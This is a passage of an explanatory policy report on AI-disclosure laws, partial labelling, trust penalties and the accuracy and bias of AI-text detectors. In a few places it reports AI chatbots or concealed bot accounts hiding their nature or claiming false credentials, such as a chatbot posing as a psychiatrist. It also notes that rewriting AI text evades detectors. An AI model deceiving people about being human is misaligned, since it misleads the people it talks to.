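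If k persuaders conceal, all k of them assert the claim whether or not it is true. On average, 400 of the honest humans also assert it if it is true, and 100 if it is false. After an unlabelled assertion, the listener should therefore believe the claim with probability

(400 + k) / (500 + 2k).

Each concealer's message deserves a belief of only 0.5, so the excess is 150 / (500 + 2k). Multiplying by k gives the total unearned belief:

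| Persuaders who disclose | Persuaders who conceal | Belief after an unlabelled assertion | Unearned belief per concealer | Total unearned belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 50% | 250 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 100 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 21.4 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

At 80% compliance, concealers are a sixth of the unlabelled speakers, and each gains about twice as much as with no disclosure. At 99%, each gains almost three times as much. Their total gain still falls with every additional disclosure because fewer concealers remain. Honest humans also benefit, since belief in what they say rises towards the justified level of 0.80.

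Decisions can change more abruptly than beliefs. Without disclosure, a buyer who needs to be 70% sure would act on nobody's word. At 80% compliance, five in six unlabelled speakers are honest, so the buyer can reasonably risk acting on any unlabelled speaker's word. The 100 concealers can then sell to this buyer, whom they could not have persuaded before.

### When labels could do more harm than good

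The result depends on the listener ignoring labelled messages, but real people often don't ignore them. Gallegos and colleagues, for instance, found that an AI label did not significantly reduce persuasion. If the 400 labelled persuaders in the 80% case still moved belief to 0.60, they would add 40 to the concealers' 21.4, for a total of 61.4, compared with 50 without any labels. The labels would have to remove about 29% of the labelled messages' effect to bring the total down to 50.

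The listener also has to know how many persuaders disclose. Someone who assumes every unlabelled speaker is an honest human raises their belief to 0.80 each time, so each concealer gains 0.30 in unearned belief. Unless at least two thirds of persuaders disclose, this person is no better off than a listener who knows the rates but has no labels. If half disclosed, the unearned belief would total 75.

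Finally, the table treats all persuaders as equally harmful, although those with the most to hide have the most reason to conceal. Suppose the 400 who disclose sell household goods and the 100 who conceal run investment scams, and that the same amount of unearned belief does h times as much harm when a scammer benefits. Without labels, the harm is

400 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.10 × h = 40 + 10h.

With labels, the sellers do no harm and the scammers do 21.4h. Labelling therefore increases total harm if h is more than 3.5. At 99% compliance, it would increase total harm only if the five remaining concealers were more than 51 times as harmful as the rest.

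A listener who knew that scammers never disclose could remain as wary of unlabelled investment offers as before. But people may learn to trust unlabelled messages in places where most operators comply with disclosure laws, and then trust them just as much where few do.

### Experiments with partly labelled content

Researchers first found a similar effect in studies of false news. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without them, which they called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persisted even when participants were given an explanation of the labelling policy.

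Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested the AI version on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and rated whether the event shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, each label lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.031).

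A rise of this size could be justified. Labels don't change how many of the 12 posts are real, so a well-informed reader's average belief across them should stay the same. If the three labeled posts lose 0.091 each, the nine unlabeled posts should gain 0.091 × 3 / 9, or about 0.030 each. The measured gain was somewhat smaller. This comparison is rough because it assumes that participants knew how common AI images were and how many had labels.

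It is less clear whether labelling some images increased belief in the unlabelled AI images. Belief in them rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.024 for real photographs. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two increases differed. A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Its two experiments tested political news posts on a total of 11,044 participants.

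Labels can also make people more likely to believe human-made misinformation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU social media posts pairing true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. When some posts carried AI labels, people more often believed false claims illustrated with human-made images. They seem to have treated the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, although it only indicated how the image was made. Complete compliance would not prevent this mistake. The arithmetic above does not account for it, because all the human speakers there are assumed to be honest.

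Two other studies found little or no effect. In one, *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that seeing labelled images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought later, unlabelled AI images were human-made. They attribute this to two opposing reactions: the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic, but also made people more suspicious of images in general.

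The other study, Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), is the only one of these tests to concentrate on AI-written text. In one of its conditions, only half of the AI-written headlines had labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that the unlabelled headlines did not gain credibility, but a small gain would have been hard to detect. The label lowered ratings by only 2.66 percentage points, and if the gain were a fifth of that, as in the German experiment, it would be about half a point.

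The effect therefore probably exists for images but is small, and there is no good evidence of it for text. People may also not expect all AI content to be labelled. Among Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants who saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, though the question may have suggested that answer. Such doubts are justified on real platforms. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content, and found that they did so inconsistently.

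A 2019 experiment suggests that partial labelling may also change how people treat the labelled messages. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and described some as AI-written. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* summarises the result, people trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

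One explanation is that AI authorship helps people choose between hosts only when some use AI and others don't. If so, a label would matter most when AI messages are common but not universal, and the penalty could fade once nearly everyone used AI. But the study measured trust in hosts, and a listener has reason to discount a persuader even when all the other speakers are persuaders too.

### What honest authors lose by disclosing

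The table also shows that the incentive to conceal grows as other persuaders comply. The expected penalty needed to deter a persuader from concealing is almost three times as large at 99% compliance as it is when nobody else discloses.

Honest people who use AI face a similar choice. Suppose someone has a chatbot draft an accurate message and checks it carefully, so that listeners should give it a 0.80 probability of being true. If listeners ignore everything with an AI label, disclosing the AI's role lowers that probability to 0.50 in their minds. At 80% compliance, sending the message without a label would leave it at 0.71.

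In experiments, people who admit to using AI are trusted less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosure lowered trust because participants considered the use of AI less legitimate, whether or not they had already suspected it. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the loss of trust was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably or thought it accurate.

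This penalty may do little to protect readers, because it can hurt the author without making the message less persuasive. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, Rae (2024) told participants that human-written content was created by a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. When participants thought AI was involved, they were less satisfied and thought worse of the creator, but they judged the content itself no differently. A law with this effect would give authors a reason to hide their AI use without making readers more cautious.

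More precise labels might do less harm to honest authors. In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label lowered ratings when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and when they got no explanation. It had no such effect when they read that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. People apparently assume the most extensive use unless told otherwise, so an unexplained label lowers ratings even for an author who used AI only for editing. But if labels are graded, an operator can choose the mildest one, and outsiders can rarely check how much the AI wrote.

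Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published fiction titles on Amazon. Books in which software detected substantial AI text sold in large numbers and took top sales ranks from other books, though none of them disclosed the use of AI. The finding relies on detectors, which can be wrong about individual books.

### Suspicion and false accusation

When books carry no AI disclosure, some readers accuse the authors of using AI. Dibia examined 863 reviews with one to three stars, collected in early 2026, for 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suggested that an AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category, including 5.7% for gardening books. Because Dibia collected the critical reviews that Amazon's customers found most helpful, the figures don't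 measure how many ordinary readers are suspicious.

Some reviewers gave evidence of AI authorship, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. When several people independently report such evidence about the same book, the accusation is fairly credible. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing, which may be unfair to a human who writes badly. Dibia did not determine which books contained AI text.

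People also tend to think that work they like was made by humans. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the effect was similar for AI and human pictures. Poems showed the same pattern. The 230 readers rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human" for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale.

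If readers treat persuasive messages in the same way, suspicion will protect them poorly, because they will mistake fluent, likeable AI messages for human ones and suspect honest people who write clumsily.

False suspicion can harm the people and organisations suspected. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Those who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some participants may have doubted the photograph because they already distrusted the outlet. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the images.

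The consequences can be much worse for an individual. Akpinar and colleagues describe a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in early 2025, after academics judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. A disclosure law doesn't help an honest person accused in this way, because human writing and undisclosed AI writing both lack a label.

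### Certifying human authors

One proposed remedy is to label human work as well. Honest humans have a reason to use such a label, whereas AI persuaders gain nothing by disclosing that they are AI. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label because, in Pennycook's study, putting "Verified" labels on some headlines removed the undeserved credibility that unlabeled headlines had gained. Readers no longer had to guess whether a headline without a warning had passed a check.

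Pictures are easier to certify than text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention that YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" when signed data in a video file confirms that a camera recorded it. Text has no equivalent, since anyone can retype a chatbot's words. Certifying that a person is responsible for an account is easier than certifying that the person wrote a particular message.

The main drawback of verifying that an author is a real person is the risk to anonymity, because whoever does the checking may keep a record of the author's identity. An employee who wants to criticise an employer might decline verification for that reason, a concern EFF also raised about bot labels. In principle, an issuer could provide a credential that proves only that its holder is a person, without revealing a name to websites or readers. Users would still have to trust the issuer to protect their identity,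 and people without accepted documents might not get a credential.

Even voluntary certification puts pressure on those who refuse it. Suppose 80% of the persuaders disclose and 400 of the 500 honest humans get a certificate. Listeners can then believe the certified humans at the full 0.80. The speakers with neither a label nor a certificate are 100 honest humans and 100 concealed persuaders, so listeners believe them at only 0.60, down from 0.71 without certificates. Total unearned belief falls from 21.4 to 10, but the uncertified honest humans lose as much credibility as the concealed persuaders. If 495 of the honest humans had certificates, listeners would believe the remaining five at only 0.51, barely more than a labelled persuader.

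Certificates would also need to be hard to borrow or buy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* found no clear difference between 30 people's brain responses to AI-generated faces and to real ones, and concluded that viewers have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label. Most readers probably have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label on AI text either. An operator who paid people to post AI messages from certified accounts could raise belief to nearly 0.80, more than omitting a label would.

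## Finding undisclosed AI messages and acting against their operators

Operators who hide their use of AI gain more credibility as others comply, so enforcing a disclosure law requires someone who can spot undisclosed AI messages. Most readers can't, but detectors, programs that estimate from a text alone whether an AI wrote it, do much better on articles of a few hundred words. Imposing a penalty also requires identifying the operator, which detectors don't do.

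### Undisclosed AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial detector called Pangram to estimate how much AI text newspapers publish. The study covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, meaning that it classified some passages as human and others as AI.

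The researchers then checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI, 2 had one that banned it and 186 had none.

Most of these newspapers had no legal duty to disclose, since SB 1001 covers only automated accounts and Article 50 did not yet apply. The audit therefore shows how rarely publishers disclose voluntarily, but it can't be used to estimate how often operators break a disclosure law.

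The opinion pages matter most for persuasion. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles from the same months. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI writing, and guest contributors such as politicians and executives were much more likely to use AI than regular columnists. Readers expect opinion pieces to be one-sided but find it harder to allow for errors. The researchers found fabricated or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human.

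All of this depends on one detector, Pangram, whose makers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram Labs, co-wrote the paper. One check in the paper makes the main result more credible. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, which is a false positive rate of 0.10%, with a 95% interval up to 0.23%. Even at 0.23%, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about 430 of the newspaper articles, far fewer than the 17,059 it flagged. Local news may produce more errors than national opinion pages, but the rate would have to be many times higher to explain the result.

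The researchers also ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labeled human, but only 78.4% of those Pangram had labeled AI. If the 78.4% rate held for every article Pangram flagged, both detectors would flag about 7% of the total.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of scientific abstracts published from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, while neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. These figures don't show how many authors disclosed using AI.

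Estimates for social media are much rougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites Meta's estimate that about 3% of its accounts were fake in late 2024, and estimates that bots made up anywhere from 25% to 68% of Twitter in 2022. Fake accounts also don't necessarily use AI.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads it and calculates the probability it would have given each word, based on the words before. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

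(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because language models favour probable words. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says GPTZero uses perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

Other detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers, neural networks that their developers train on large collections of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. The network may learn signs that nobody has described, so a person whose writing it flags cannot easily check why.

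Both kinds of detector score a text and label it AI-written if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI texts. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that raising Originality.ai's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the false positive rate from 0.27% to 0.11% but doubled the share of GPT-4.1 texts the detector missed, from 11% to 22%.

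No detector can avoid errors altogether if people and AI systems sometimes write the same thing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the limit with an imaginary detector that knows exactly how likely a person and an AI are to produce each possible text. It always guesses the likelier source, so it is wrong whenever the text came from the less likely one. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

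½ × (the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities).

If the sum is 0.2, even this detector misclassifies 10% of texts. A short message such as "Thanks, see you Monday" could come from a person or an AI, while a long article gives the detector more evidence. Rewriting AI text generally makes detectors less likely to identify it.

### What a score of 98% means

A teacher or moderator who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as the chance that an AI wrote the text. Schnell points out that the number may be something else, such as the share of sentences that look AI-written or a raw score from 0 to 100.

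Even a correctly calculated probability depends on how common AI texts were in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a text's 98% probability of being AI-written is correct where half of all texts come from an AI. The evidence then favours AI by 49 to 1. Where only 5% of texts come from an AI, the odds are 1 to 19 before reading and 49 to 19 afterwards, which is a probability of 72%. Where only 1% do, the probability is 33%.

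A simple flag needs the same correction. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 messages come from an AI, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 AI messages and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. That makes 545 flags, of which 17% are wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.08%, only about 8 flags are wrong. The table also shows what happens when AI messages are rarer:

| False positive rate | Wrong flags if 500 of 10,000 messages are AI | Wrong flags if 50 of 10,000 messages are AI |
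|---|---|---|
| 4% | 380 of 830 (46%) | 398 of 443 (90%) |
| 1% | 95 of 545 (17%) | about 100 of 145 (69%) |
| 0.08% | about 8 of 458 (2%) | about 8 of 53 (15%) |

An investigator would usually look at several messages from one account. With a 1% false positive rate, someone who has written 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that university applicants were more likely to get a false flag somewhere in their application than on any single essay.

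Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of AI authorship than one, but not as strong as they look. In the example, one flag multiplies the odds by 90, and two independent flags would multiply them by 8,100. But the detector's errors are probably not independent, because a person who writes like an AI will trigger it repeatedly.

### Error rates in independent tests

Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago who declared no conflict of interest, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested newer versions on 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 writers. It also had three 2026 models write 297 texts from a plain request and 297 in imitation of a particular author.

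| Detector | False positives, Jabarian and Imas | False positives, Epoch AI | AI texts missed, plain request | AI texts missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The choice of detector matters. RoBERTa, an older free detector that Jabarian and Imas included for comparison, flagged over 90% of the human passages as AI-written at most thresholds. A rule that lets platforms or courts rely on "AI detection" without naming a standard would allow them to use such a tool.

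Establishing a very low error rate requires a large sample. The 0.08% in the worked example is Jabarian and Imas's figure for Pangram on 300 news articles, with a threshold chosen to suit those same articles. A single error in 300 would be 0.33%, so the figure is presumably an average over comparisons with four AI models. Even zero errors in 300 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Pangram's result on all 1,992 passages is better evidence, since zero errors there suggests a true rate below about 0.15%.

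*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but those samples are too small to rule out a 1% error rate. The human texts came from a public benchmark, and the detectors' makers may have trained them on similar material.

Short messages are harder to classify, and many social media posts are under 50 words. At that length, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.3%. Originality.ai returned no score for some short passages.

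A "mixed" verdict is also less reliable than an "AI" verdict. On admissions essays written before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave a false "AI" verdict. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised Pangram's false positive rate considerably, and GPTZero's rose tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. The newspaper audit counted mixed articles as AI use, but it found few errors when it applied the same rule to older opinion pieces.

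Detectors also often flag human writing that an AI has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human Arabic articles, and about 88% after either of two models had lightly polished them.

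Such a flag correctly indicates that an AI was used on the text, but it doesn't show whether the AI supplied the argument. The European Commission exempts grammar corrections and light polishing from the duty to mark AI output, so an authority that treated every flag as undisclosed AI authorship would accuse people over edits the law allows.

### Errors against non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. According to Schnell, the average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Liang and colleagues traced the difference largely to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable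 a text is, because people writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

More recent evidence suggests that the bias depends on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Four that rely on simple word statistics flagged practically every manuscript, while Binoculars flagged almost none.

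The manuscripts came from a professional editing company that employs one of the researchers, so the team could compare each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited. Editing lowered the share flagged by one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share flagged by another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. This suggests that non-native phrasing alone didn't cause the flags. Style clearly affects the verdicts, but the study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show how much worse non-native writers fare.

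The 2023 explanation doesn't hold in every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech write less predictably than native speakers, the reverse of the English result. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found that they didn't disadvantage non-native writers.

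It is unclear whether the best commercial detectors still have the bias. Jabarian and Imas, like Epoch AI, grouped their results by genre rather than by the author's first language. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin advises against testing texts that short, but most chat messages and comments are under 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

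### From a flag to a penalty

When the operator is known, an investigator may not need a detector. The investigator can open a shop's chat window, record whether a notice appears and ask the chatbot whether it is human. Hidden accounts are much harder to investigate, such as an automated account that posts "As a nurse at the county hospital, I'm voting no".

Someone first has to suspect that an account is posting AI messages. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts on Reddit for four months, and the moderators learned about them from the researchers themselves.

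The investigator must then connect the account to a person or organisation, which a detector can't do. The platform may hold an email address, payment details or connection records, but it will usually require a legal order before handing them over, and the details may be false.

Detecting AI-written text doesn't prove that a bot posted it. A volunteer who pastes AI-written posts by hand would trigger the same flags as a bot, but SB 1001 covers only the bot. The timing of the posts or the records of the company that supplied the language model might help prove automation. Schnell similarly argues that a student text's resemblance to AI writing doesn't establish who produced it, and that neither the resemblance nor the authorship establishes that a particular person broke a rule.

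SB 1001 also requires proof of the operator's intent. The instructions given to the model could provide that proof, for example if they told the bot to pose as a nurse, but only the operator or the model's supplier is likely to have those instructions. Under Maine's law and Article 50, an authority does not have to prove intent.

Finally, the authority has to be able to act against the operator. A fine is hard to collect from someone abroad who has no property or business partners in the country that imposes it. The listener's location can also be a problem, because SB 1001 requires a listener in California, and Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) warns that it is often difficult or impossible to tell where an online user is.

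If each of these five steps succeeded half the time, a rate invented for illustration, about 3% of violations would end in a penalty. At SB 1001's maximum of $2,500, the expected penalty per violation would be about $78.

Lawmakers could improve these odds by requiring operators of automated accounts to keep their instructions and message logs, and model suppliers to keep records of which customer generated which text. This would reduce privacy, since the logs may contain other people's conversations. Schnell recommends preserving evidence while someone produces a text instead of trying to reconstruct its history from the wording. If an account replies to messages, investigators can also question it and base each question on the last answer, which gives them more evidence than a finished post would.

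### The enforcement record

No prosecution or penalty under SB 1001 appears to have become public in the seven years since it took effect. The same seems true of the newer state disclosure laws, although a settlement or small local case could easily go unreported. Article 50 has applied for only about two months, so a completed case would be surprising.

The lack of cases under SB 1001 has several likely causes. California expected enforcement to take less than one full-time lawyer, and people who don't know they are dealing with a bot don't complain. Prosecutors also have easier laws to use. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that state attorneys general are already acting on AI under consumer-protection and professional licensing laws, without waiting for AI-specific ones.

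In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. The complaint alleges deceptive practices and exploitation of children's data, partly under a privacy law that had been in force for eight days, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

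Pennsylvania has also sued the company, over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist. Part of the defence is that users who have been told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it (Dechert, 2026). If courts accept this, a notice could protect a company even when its chatbot goes on to claim false credentials. A bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would block a similar defence, so operators could not escape liability under the bill by telling people that the chatbot isn't human.

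These lawsuits concern a well-known company whose product is openly an AI, so they don't show that any authority can find and punish an operator who hides.

The California Assembly committee working on AB 410 conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots. It argued that notices from everyone else would still teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. This is possible, but the experiments on partly labelled images offer slight evidence of the opposite.

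### Duties on platforms

Platforms see every post and hold the account records, so they are better placed than a prosecutor to find hidden bots. But neither SB 1001 nor Article 50 requires platforms to look for them.

China requires more. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, make platforms check what users upload and choose among three labels:

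- If the file contains a machine-readable mark, the platform labels the content as AI-generated.
- If there is no mark but the user declares the use of AI, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

This rule can reach operators who don't disclose their use of AI, which a duty on operators alone cannot do. It is better suited to images and video than to persuasive text. A comment typed or pasted into a box doesn't come with a file, so unless the user discloses the AI, the platform has to rely on traces in the wording, and short comments contain few of them.

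The base rates also make the "suspected" label risky. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, 5% of them by AI, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly label 950,000 human posts a day. At 0.08%, it would still mislabel 76,000. "Suspected" is more honest than stating flatly that a post is by AI, but readers may not notice the difference, and people whose posts are labeled would need a way to appeal.

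Platforms have enforced their own rules poorly, as Indicator's test of their AI labels showed. Most large social networks also restrict bots, but the California Assembly committee cites a study in which researchers created accounts run by AI models and the platforms neither detected nor removed them. The committee thought that platforms should want to enforce their rules because advertisers pay to reach real people. But removing bots also lowers a platform's user count, which gives it a reason not to search for them thoroughly.

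Jabarian and Imas suggest requiring regular public audits of platforms' detectors, similar to stress tests for banks. An auditor could post a known mixture of human and AI messages, then count the AI messages the platform missed and the human messages it labelled as AI.
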